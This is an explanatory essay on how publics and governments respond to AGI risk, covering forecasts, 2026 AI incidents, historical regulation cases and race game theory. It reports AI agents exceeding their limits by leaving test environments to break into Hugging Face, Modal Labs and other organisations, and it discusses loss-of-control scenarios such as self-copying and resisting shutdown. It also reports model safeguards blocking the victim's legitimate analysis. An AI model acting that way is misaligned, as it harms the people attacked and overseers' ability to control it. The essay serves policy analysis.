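# How the public and governments respond to the risk of artificial general intelligence, and what regulators can do about it

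## The risk, and who can respond to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it, and some of their own researchers believe it could escape human control and, at worst, kill everyone. For a long time, it was mainly specialists who worried about this. In 2026 the concern spread to voters, legislatures and heads of government, partly because AI models broke into the computer systems of outside organisations without being told to.

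Experts disagree by decades about when AGI might arrive, and their views of the danger range from negligible to a 50% chance of extinction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), for which over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may lock in measures that do not work, but if they wait for proof, they may leave people open to serious harm.

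### The terms

Most definitions of AGI would include a system that did the desk work of an accountant, a lawyer and a programmer as well as competent people in those jobs, and would exclude a chess program. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds no agreed definition and notes that many proposed ones come from AI companies and mix in features of those companies' own models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that language models drafted and researchers checked, defines AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and scores models in ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning and memory; GPT-5, then a leading model, scored 57 percent. When the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026,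 22.3 percent answered that AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is small, but it gives an idea of how much people who use the term can disagree.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in most intellectual fields, such as a system that outdid the best specialists in virology, contract law and chip design. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. A model might design and test its successor, which then repeats the work faster. This is one way AGI could quickly become superintelligence. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, counts AI's help in creating better AI as an early form of recursive self-improvement, which he distinguishes from a system that modifies itself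 with full autonomy.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so many laws instead use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers usually estimate it at six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Training compute appeals to legislators because developers can calculate it before training begins. But it is a rough guide to capability, since Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after the initial training.

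### Three dangers

Public debate tends to group several dangers together. NDTV's *A Tale Of Two Strategies* summarises a set of warnings from January 2026 in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named AI systems acting against human interests, cyberwarfare and bioterrorism, large-scale job losses, and mass surveillance by authoritarian governments. These dangers have different causes, and a measure that helps with one may do nothing for another.

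Misuse, in which an AI system does what a person with bad intentions wants, is the most familiar kind of risk. In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI in an attack on about 30 companies and government agencies (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). Developers can train models to refuse harmful requests, and the police can look for the culprit.

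Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both passive cases, where people cede control, and active cases, where AI systems undermine it. A ministry would lose control passively if it handed so many decisions to AI that no official could follow or reverse them. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, using software tools) would actively undermine control if it copied itself to outside servers to keep running.

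An agent could become dangerous without anyone building malice into it, because developers cannot fully predict what a model will learn. It may pick up a goal that merely coincided with theirs during training. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Such a mistake matters little in a game. The worry about more capable systems is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so an agent with the wrong goal would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. To do serious harm, the agent would also need to be able to get round its overseers, tend to use that ability, and have access to something important.

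AI can cause social upheaval even when it works as advertised and no one uses it to commit a crime, because the harm comes from many companies adopting it. Safety tests on a model would not detect this danger, since the model is working as intended. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could affect the tasks of around 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 percent in emerging ones. The effect on employment is unclear. Research from the United States and Denmark found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and its overall employment, but several other studies found fewer young people working in the most exposed occupations.

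These risks overlap. Someone could deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control, and the competitive pressure that leads firms to replace staff with AI also leads them to let it make decisions. The distinction still matters for interpreting polls. Most of the researchers in the Cybernews poll saw the major risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society, so a respondent who is "worried about AI" may not be thinking of loss of control.

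### How near, and how likely

AI Futures, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects fast progress. Its update for the second quarter of 2026 forecasts the arrival of the "automated coder", a milestone short of AGI. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's favoured method starts from the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts that factor at 2 today, assumes that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and expects the automated coder at a factor of 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, a little over four doublings, which takes about 21 months. Comparing events with *AI 2027* gives an earlier date, mid-2027, if progress continues at three quarters of the scenario's pace. Another forecaster is more cautious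 and gives a 60 percent chance by January 2030. All these figures assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention.

The starting number is uncertain. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at 4 in an internal survey, whereas METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study whose results it thinks are too low. But if Kokotajlo had started from 1.1 instead of 2, the same calculation would give a little over three years, so even an error that large would delay the milestone by less than a year and a half. Slower doubling would delay it more. If the doubling time were ten months instead of five, the wait would double to three and a half years.

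The slower view comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which polled AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* sets a demanding test for AGI. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median estimate for its arrival was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039; the superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a chance of roughly one in five by 2039, so even on this slower view governments may have less time than the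 2050 estimate suggests.

The two forecasts differ partly because they define the milestone differently. An automated coder is a much lower bar than a system that beats top professionals everywhere. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. But definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, because people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. It is also hard to tell from the forecasters' records who is right, since they have erred in opposite directions. The institute's experts expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, but METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model before their survey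 had closed. AI Futures expected faster progress than has occurred, and estimates that actual progress has been 70 to 90 percent as fast as in its scenario.

Numerical estimates of the danger are personal judgements. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives about a 50 percent chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), considers the risk from present models low but puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) call claims of an imminent AGI apocalypse spurious and see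 a bigger threat in the reckless expansion of computing that comes with the race for AGI.

Experiments narrow this disagreement only a little. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The most common weakness in the studies was artificial test conditions, which may not predict how a model behaves in real use. Experts can also disagree about the same property. Uuk and colleagues rate situational awareness, a model's ability to recognise facts about itself and its circumstances, as weakly implausible. The study with the soundest methods found evidence against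 it, and two studies that found evidence for it could not rule out that the models were repeating memorised text. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, report that leading models are starting to show situational awareness reliably in tests. The review by Uuk and colleagues covers systems only up to mid-2025.

### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. ACS's *'Superhuman' AI agents are actively stealing your data* traces the year's alarm about AI's hacking abilities to the company's release and later withdrawal of its Mythos model, and notes that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft showed comparable tools. At that stage, people mostly feared that criminals or hostile states might misuse such a model.

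On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had likely carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August. The agents were taking part in a test of hacking ability and were supposed to stay inside a closed environment. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. The agents also took data from a second company, Modal Labs, according to ACS. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so it used a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This should concern regulators, because safeguards against misuse hindered the victim.

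Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Veiga names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

Whether the models "went rogue" or people lost control of them depends on how those terms are defined. Veiga defines going rogue as an AI acting beyond the task it was asked to perform, which the models did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reserves "loss of control" for cases with no clear path to regaining it, and here people did regain it. Hattiangadi and colleagues put both "gone rogue" and "attacked" in quotation marks when they describe the Hugging Face case. The most defensible description is a warning incident, a real but limited harm that shows a larger danger is possible. It weakens an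 earlier reassurance that troubling behaviour appeared only in laboratories, although the agents were still in a test when they left its bounds. By September, researchers were resigning in protest, company heads were calling for a slower pace, and the incidents had become a political matter.

### Who can act

Voters choose who holds office but seldom decide the content of rules. But they can make it politically risky for officials to ignore a subject. American voters gave Democrats control of Congress in November 2026, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicts that the new majority will try to introduce AI safeguards.

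Legislatures write binding law, and create and fund agencies. Only they can require every developer in a country to submit to outside checks, but they are slow, and in federal systems national and state legislatures can both regulate AI. Several American states have passed AI laws, and Congress has not agreed whether federal law should override them. Presidents and prime ministers can act faster. They can direct ministries, decide what the state buys, restrict chip exports and negotiate abroad. Actions they take without a statute are easier to undo, and some are not binding, such as the voluntary accord that President Donald Trump signed with six technology executives in September.

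Regulators apply the law to particular companies. Depending on their mandate, they can demand documents, examine models, impose fines or keep a product off the market. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess, which gives its AI Office a specific risk to ask them about. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, test models. Courts interpret statutes, award damages and can strike down rules, but only after somebody brings a case, so they are a poor defence against irreversible harm. Countries acting together can agree on limits that each would refuse alone for fear of falling behind a rival. No world authority can force them to comply, so the value of such an agreement depends largely on how well compliance can be checked.

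All of them depend on the developers for information. Frontier companies are best placed to know how much of their research is already done by AI, but Sarma and colleagues warn that competition and fear of regulation may make them reluctant to share that information.

### Kinds of evidence

There are many kinds of evidence on how people and governments respond, but none is strong enough to rely on alone. Political theory offers reasons to expect one response over another, but scholars can test it on only a few earlier technologies, which differ from AI in important ways. Opinion polls record what people say, which is a poor guide to salience, the weight an issue has when they vote or act. Survey experiments isolate what makes a proposal popular, though only among respondents who give up nothing by choosing it. Elections and lobbying involve real stakes, but their outcomes have so many causes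 that it is hard to tell how much is due to AI. Crisis exercises let officials respond to a situation that has not yet occurred, using a scenario the organisers wrote. Government announcements are better evidence of intentions than of results. Laws on AI are mostly too new to have a record of enforcement, most bills never pass, and the text of an international agreement does not show whether its signatories comply. The results of expert surveys depend on who replies and how the questions are worded, and wording alone can shift the predicted date of AGI by ten to fifteen years.

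## What political theory predicts, tested on earlier technologies

Political scientists and economists give several reasons why governments are slow to control a dangerous technology. Politicians may ignore it until there is a disaster. Companies that would bear the cost of a rule may fight harder against it than the public that would benefit fights for it. Officials may not know what to regulate while the technology is young. Each country may also fear that its rivals will keep developing the technology if it holds back. All of these obstacles could arise with AGI, and they call for different remedies. Better evidence, for example, helps officials who do not know what to regulate, but it may do little to reassure a country that distrusts its rival.

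Earlier technologies provide a rough test of each explanation. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the first attempts to control nuclear weapons. They warn that such an episode is a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore look closely at how decision makers formed their beliefs. The same caution applies to any one accident or treaty.

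### Shocks and nuclear accidents

Most policies change little for years and then change a great deal at once. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call this pattern punctuated equilibrium. In quiet periods, a small circle of officials, legislators and companies treats the subject as a technical matter, and resistance cancels out pressure for change. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* calls this negative feedback. Rapid change comes from positive feedback. People begin to see the subject differently; for example, those who associated nuclear power with cheap electricity start to associate it with cancer. Courts, newspapers and other committees then get involved, which attracts still more people.

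A focusing event, which *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* defines as sudden, rare and harmful, can start such a change but is seldom enough on its own. In John Kingdon's theory of agenda setting, policy changes when three "streams" meet. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes these as a problem that policymakers recognise, a workable proposal and a favourable political climate. A disaster can make the problem obvious and change the public mood, but somebody usually needs to have worked out the proposal beforehand.

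The theory predicts that governments will do little of substance about AGI until an AI system causes visible harm, and will then quickly adopt whatever proposals are ready. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* bases this argument on the best-known American nuclear accident.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, partly melted down, but little radiation escaped. According to *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, about 60 percent of Americans had supported building nuclear plants before the accident and about 30 percent had opposed it, but opinion shifted at once and the public successfully demanded legislation. A presidential commission criticised the plant's operator and the federal regulator, and the industry created its own body to inspect plants. American utilities ordered no new reactors for roughly three decades.

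The accident at Three Mile Island sped up a change that was already under way, which is a weaker effect than the simple version of the theory suggests. Utilities had begun cancelling reactors several years earlier, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly. In 1974, Congress had broken up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Baumgartner and Jones themselves, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), date the collapse of the industry's protected position to before the accident.

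Some disasters also produce more law than others. *After Disaster* (Birkland) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had intangible effects, and the policy results were less concrete. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) finds that interest groups often try to widen or contain an issue after a disaster. Groups that oppose new rules therefore also take part in the dispute over what an accident means.

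The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 was a much larger shock. It spread radioactive material over much of Europe. Within five months governments had adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping each other afterwards. They moved this fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had issued voluntary guidelines on both subjects in the previous two years. It took them until 1994 to adopt a convention on how safely countries must run their plants. This fits Kingdon's account well, since the proposals that passed quickly required little of governments, were uncontroversial and had already been drafted.

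Countries responded differently to Chernobyl. Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums in 1987, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990, while France kept building new ones. Grossman, in *Punctuations, Institutions, and the Diversity of Nuclear Power*, finds that the same energy shocks affected nuclear policy differently even in neighbouring countries. A large AI accident could likewise lead one government to stop a kind of AI development and another to continue it.

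The AI breaches of 2026 resemble Three Mile Island more than the Exxon Valdez, because they alarmed specialists but left little to film. This suggests that hearings and reporting duties will come before costly restrictions. But the comparison with nuclear power is too optimistic for two reasons. American utilities were also private, but they already needed a government licence to build and run a reactor, so regulators could tighten existing requirements. Reactors also take years to build, which gave governments time to learn from an accident before many more plants opened, whereas AI developers can release a more capable model within months of a warning incident. The theory also assumes that a government still functions after the shock, which would not be true in the worst cases of loss of control.

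### Concentrated interests and the ozone layer

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would save each of 300 million people $10 and cost five companies $400 million each. The public would gain $3 billion and the companies would lose $2 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company has good reason to hire lobbyists to avoid losing $400 million, whereas hardly anyone will write to a legislator to save $10.

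James Q. Wilson built on this in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) by asking who bears the burden of a policy and who benefits. When the burden falls on a few and many benefit, he expected a law to pass only if a skilled politician or campaigner could rally the public, often with the help of a scandal or crisis. Most rules on frontier AI are of this kind. Developers have less incentive to resist rules on AGI because a catastrophe would also kill them and their shareholders, but they still have some. A company that takes a risk with everyone's life bears only a small part of the possible harm, and it keeps much of the profit from being first.

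Companies can also resist regulation by spreading doubt. Baum (2018), in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, defines politicised scepticism as public doubt that serves some purpose other than better understanding. The tactic goes back to the 1950s, when the tobacco industry promoted the idea that scientists were still unsure whether smoking caused cancer. Companies can avoid regulation without winning the argument if legislators believe that experts still disagree.

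Baum gives several reasons to think the tactic would work unusually well for superintelligence. Many of the people best able to judge the danger work on building the technology, whereas tobacco growers were not the leading experts on cancer. Some of the companies also run the search engines and social networks through which the public gets its information. The uncertainty may also last, because we have no theory of how an intelligence greater than our own would behave that is comparable to the simple physics of how greenhouse gases warm the planet, and experiments could be too dangerous.

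When he wrote, however, Baum found only hints of politicised scepticism. He cites a survey of 45 projects to build AGI in which only two dismissed concerns about the risk. He also foresaw that companies might instead express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their environmental work. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that the fear of superintelligence comes from "particular corridors of power" and has little to do with scientific consensus. Either accusation may be true of particular people, but neither is evidence about whether the danger is real. Sceptics of superintelligence also don't always oppose regulation. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues against a proposed treaty to ban superintelligence but supports a regulatory framework for advanced AI.

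The best example of a concentrated industry losing such a fight is the regulation of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable gases that manufacturers put into refrigerators, spray cans and foam for decades. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that sunlight would break CFCs apart high in the atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields us from ultraviolet light. Producers disputed the science, though DuPont, the largest, promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a danger to health. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but the industry organised against further limits, and progress stalled in the early 1980s.

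In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC consumption by 1999. In 1988 DuPont announced that it would phase out production, and in 1990 governments agreed to end nearly all use of the chemicals. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the protocol.

Olson and Wilson explain the decade of delay better than they explain how it ended. The ozone hole helped end it, though governments signed the protocol before field measurements had settled what caused the hole. It mattered at least as much that the concentrated interest had split, with some producers now standing to gain from a common rule. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's sales, and the company was well placed to sell substitutes. As American regulation became more likely, American producers also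 had a reason to want rules that bound their foreign competitors. Governments put pressure on other countries to join by restricting trade in CFCs with those that did not.

This suggests watching for the point at which leading AI developers would gain more from a rule that binds everyone than from no rule. That point may be harder to reach than it was for CFCs, because AGI is the main goal of several developers rather than a small product line. Narrower AI systems could give users many of the same benefits, but they would not give a company or an army the advantage of having the most capable system. The negotiators in Montreal could also measure tonnes of each chemical, weighted by how much ozone it destroys, but there is no agreed unit for how close an AI system has come to escaping control. This makes doubt easier to maintain and a limit harder to write.

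### Acting before the harm is known

David Collingridge described a different problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). According to the summary in *To regulate or not* (2019), a technology's impact is hard to predict until the technology is highly developed and widely used. By then people depend on it, and changing it is expensive. In 1900, planners could have cheaply designed cities to need fewer cars, but few people foresaw traffic jams and suburbs.

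For AGI, Collingridge's argument predicts the "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and too late that Bengio and colleagues describe. It also gives a reason why acting gets harder the longer governments wait. Collingridge still thought control was possible, and he advised governments to choose measures that they could easily correct when they learned more.

Biologists tried something close to this in the 1970s. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some worried that a harmless gut bacterium might acquire the genes of a cancer virus and escape. In 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. Scientists largely complied, though no law required them to.

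In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed to let most experiments go ahead under safeguards that became stricter as the estimated hazard rose. Low-risk work needed only good laboratory practice, while riskier work needed special facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines, which set four levels of physical containment and prohibited a few experiments. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, after years of work had produced none of the feared accidents.

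The case shows that people can control a technology before they understand its harms, provided that they begin cautiously and can revise the rules later. Revision was easier because the guidelines were conditions on research grants, which NIH could change itself. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered bills to put controls into law but passed none. A statute would have covered private companies, for which the guidelines were voluntary, but it would also have been harder to loosen once the fears receded.

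Asilomar is a doubtful model for AI, partly because the feared organism never appeared, so we don't know whether the guidelines would have stopped it. The participants also set aside biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, and concentrated on laboratory accidents, where their expertise gave them authority. They had much less to lose than AI companies do, since scientists who waited a few months lost time and perhaps a publication. NIH paid for much of the research and could withdraw its money, whereas investors and customers pay for frontier AI.

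The comparison is also weak on containment. A weakened bacterium does not look for a way out of the laboratory, but the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face left a supposedly closed test environment. Any rule that allows more dangerous work when containment is better depends on someone being able to judge the containment, and that judgement is much less reliable for AI.

The dilemma also applies differently to existing AI than to superintelligence. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI is already a major economic technology in use around the world, which makes it hard to return to the stage when it could be easily reshaped. Nobody has built superintelligence, so no business relies on it yet, and stopping or delaying it would put few existing users out of work. But the chips and research that might lead to superintelligence also improve ordinary products, so a rule aimed at preventing it would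 hold back those products to some extent. There is still a good argument for starting with strict rules, since Collingridge assumed that late correction would be expensive, and after a permanent loss of control it could be impossible.

### The race as a game

A government that has understood the risk, overcome the lobbyists and written a sensible rule may still hesitate if it expects a rival country to go ahead. A simple game shows when that expectation is a good reason to race. Two countries, A and B, each choose to race towards AGI or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets a benefit of 6. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both race, each gets 5, because neither wins a clear advantage and both spend resources on competing. If at least one country races, there is also a probability p of a catastrophe that reduces each country's payoff by 100. The numbers are illustrative,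 and only their relative sizes matter. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 2 − 100p, 10 − 100p |
| A races | 10 − 100p, 2 − 100p | 5 − 100p, 5 − 100p |

If A expects B to hold back, A gets 6 by holding back too and 10 − 100p by racing, so racing is better only if p is below 4 percent. If A expects B to race, A gets 5 − 100p by racing and 2 − 100p by holding back. Racing is then better by 3 whatever p is, because the catastrophe is equally likely either way.

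Below 4 percent, racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At 2 percent, both countries race and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if both held back. Above 4 percent, each country does best by doing what the other does, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. At 10 percent, mutual restraint gives 6 each and mutual racing gives minus 5 each. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma because the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other.

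The game also shows how much trust a country needs. When p is above 4 percent, A does better by holding back if it believes the probability that B will too is greater than 3/(100p − 1). A must therefore be more than 75 percent confident in B's restraint when p is 5 percent. That threshold falls to about 33 percent when p is 10 percent, and to about 16 percent when p is 20 percent. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues more generally that the worse a race would be compared with restraint, the less certain each side has to be that the other will hold back, so a treaty could work with imperfect verification.

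These results depend on several assumptions, most importantly that one racer is as dangerous as two. Suppose instead that each racer adds its own risk, so the danger is p if one races and 2p if both do. If its rival raced, A would get 5 − 200p by racing and 2 − 100p by holding back. Mutual racing would then stop being stable once p exceeded 3 percent. Above 4 percent, restraint would be the best choice whatever the rival did, so neither side would need to trust the other. The truth is probably in between, because a second racer makes both hurry but a lone racer could still destroy everyone.

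*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleakest result because it assumes that a country can't change the probability of catastrophe by waiting. The size of the catastrophe then has no effect on the decision. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that holds its fire can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Whether restraint by one country would lower the risk from AGI is partly an empirical question. It might, if the leading country's progress spurs on its rivals or gives them research to steal.

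The 4 percent threshold is the extra gain from racing alone (4) divided by the loss from catastrophe. If leaders valued winning alone at 30 instead of 10, they would race against a restrained rival at any risk below 24 percent. Their decisions depend on the risk they believe in. If A believes that p is 10 percent and B believes that it is 1 percent, B races whatever A does, and A, knowing this, races as well. The more sceptical country determines the outcome, so successfully sowing doubt about the risk in one country can start a race that the other considers mad.

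The game also leaves out much of politics by assuming that two equal countries choose once and that restraint is perfectly safe. Real countries can watch each other and respond over many years, which makes restraint easier to sustain, but their governments can also change, which makes it harder.

### Which game are countries playing?

Much of the academic dispute over an AI race is about these inputs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma because states care more about their relative capability than about absolute safety. Defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while losing control of AI is a future one. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) starts from the same kind of game. But *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a model of the race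 to include existential risk that accumulates, and finds that conditions for cooperation can then appear.

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing to superintelligence even if it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as people who want the United States to win the race assume. In that case, China would have good reason to sabotage or attack an American project before it finished. Losing control of a system able to defeat a superpower's army would also be extremely dangerous, and a small group in charge of it could overthrow its own government. In the paper's illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and only 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 2.

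They admit that even a frightened state might go ahead. If American leaders saw a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own system, but a 20 percent chance that China would build one if the United States did not, and considered the two outcomes equally bad, they would build it. This is why the argument that "they will do it anyway" is powerful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that racing makes a rival more likely to race, so the 20 percent is partly a result of the American decision.

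*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race to superintelligence between a leading state and a lagging one. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from surveys of researchers, and works out how bad the catastrophe must be before each state prefers to pause. When the perceived harm is great enough, both pause. At intermediate levels, they may face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. When the states are almost level and fear each other more than the technology, both race. A pause is easier to reach when the winner gains less, and when there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all.

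This is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their affiliation does not affect the logic, but the argument relies heavily on the 15 percent figure, which summarises opinions rather than measurements.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the worry about laggards. Participants raced to develop a technology and could do so safely or unsafely. They responded to their opponent's previous choice, and those who fell behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. The players were not governments, but the result suggests that a pause by the leader may not restrain a competitor who sees a chance to catch up.

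An AGI race may also involve more than two players. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Roussel and colleagues defend the two-country model by arguing that few states have enough computing power and talent. That argument is reasonable for now, but cheaper training would weaken it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also warns that racing encourages secrecy, which would make it harder for each side to tell whether the other was holding back.

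### The Baruch Plan

Governments faced such a choice at the start of the nuclear age. Before the first bomb was built, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about international control. In March 1946 an American committee proposed a United Nations authority that would own all the material for bombs and run every dangerous nuclear facility. Zaidi and Dafoe find that this radical idea gained support because the technology was so frightening and the recent war had made ordinary politics look inadequate.

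President Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," Baruch told the United Nations on 14 June 1946 (quoted in Williams 2005). He had toughened the proposal so that no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the first step would be a survey of Soviet nuclear resources. The United States would keep its bombs until the last stage. The Soviet Union proposed instead that all bombs be destroyed within three months and that the veto remain. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a refusal. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the world had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

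Zaidi and Dafoe think that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to bomb the Soviet programme, and a staged transfer would always have left one side exposed. Trust and verification failed, as the game predicts when p is high.

Many American officials, however, were confident that their monopoly would last for years and did not worry much about an arms race, even though two of the government's senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries might catch up within four years. Stalin was set on having his own bomb and does not appear to have feared its destructive effects or an arms race. In the terms of the game, both sides acted as if p were low, so they were closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a trust dilemma. Verification alone cannot solve that problem, because leaders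 first have to believe that winning would be dangerous for the winner.

The episode also supports the fear that a race can tempt countries to attack. While the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, generals, journalists and even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher sympathetic to pacifism, argued for threatening or using force to stop the Soviet programme. The United States never attacked, because the public was tired of war, officials underestimated Soviet progress, and a strike would probably have led to a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. These reasons had little to do with any agreement between the two sides.

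AI differs from early nuclear technology in ways that could make international control easier or harder. Zaidi and Dafoe note that today's great powers know more about each other and have less sharply opposed economic systems than the United States and the Soviet Union did. In most other respects, AI looks harder to control. States owned the early nuclear programmes, but private companies lead in AI, so governments would have to control those companies before they could promise anything to each other. Satellites and seismometers can detect missile silos and bomb tests more easily than anyone can detect what a data centre is training. The economic value of nuclear energy was uncertain in 1946, whereas a limit on AI would cost businesses money immediately. A country that can reliably destroy its enemy after being attacked gains little from more warheads, but there is no obvious level at which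 more capable AI stops being useful.

People in 1946 had also seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, and governments still did not reach an agreement. The danger from AGI is more theoretical, and no one has yet seen it at full scale.

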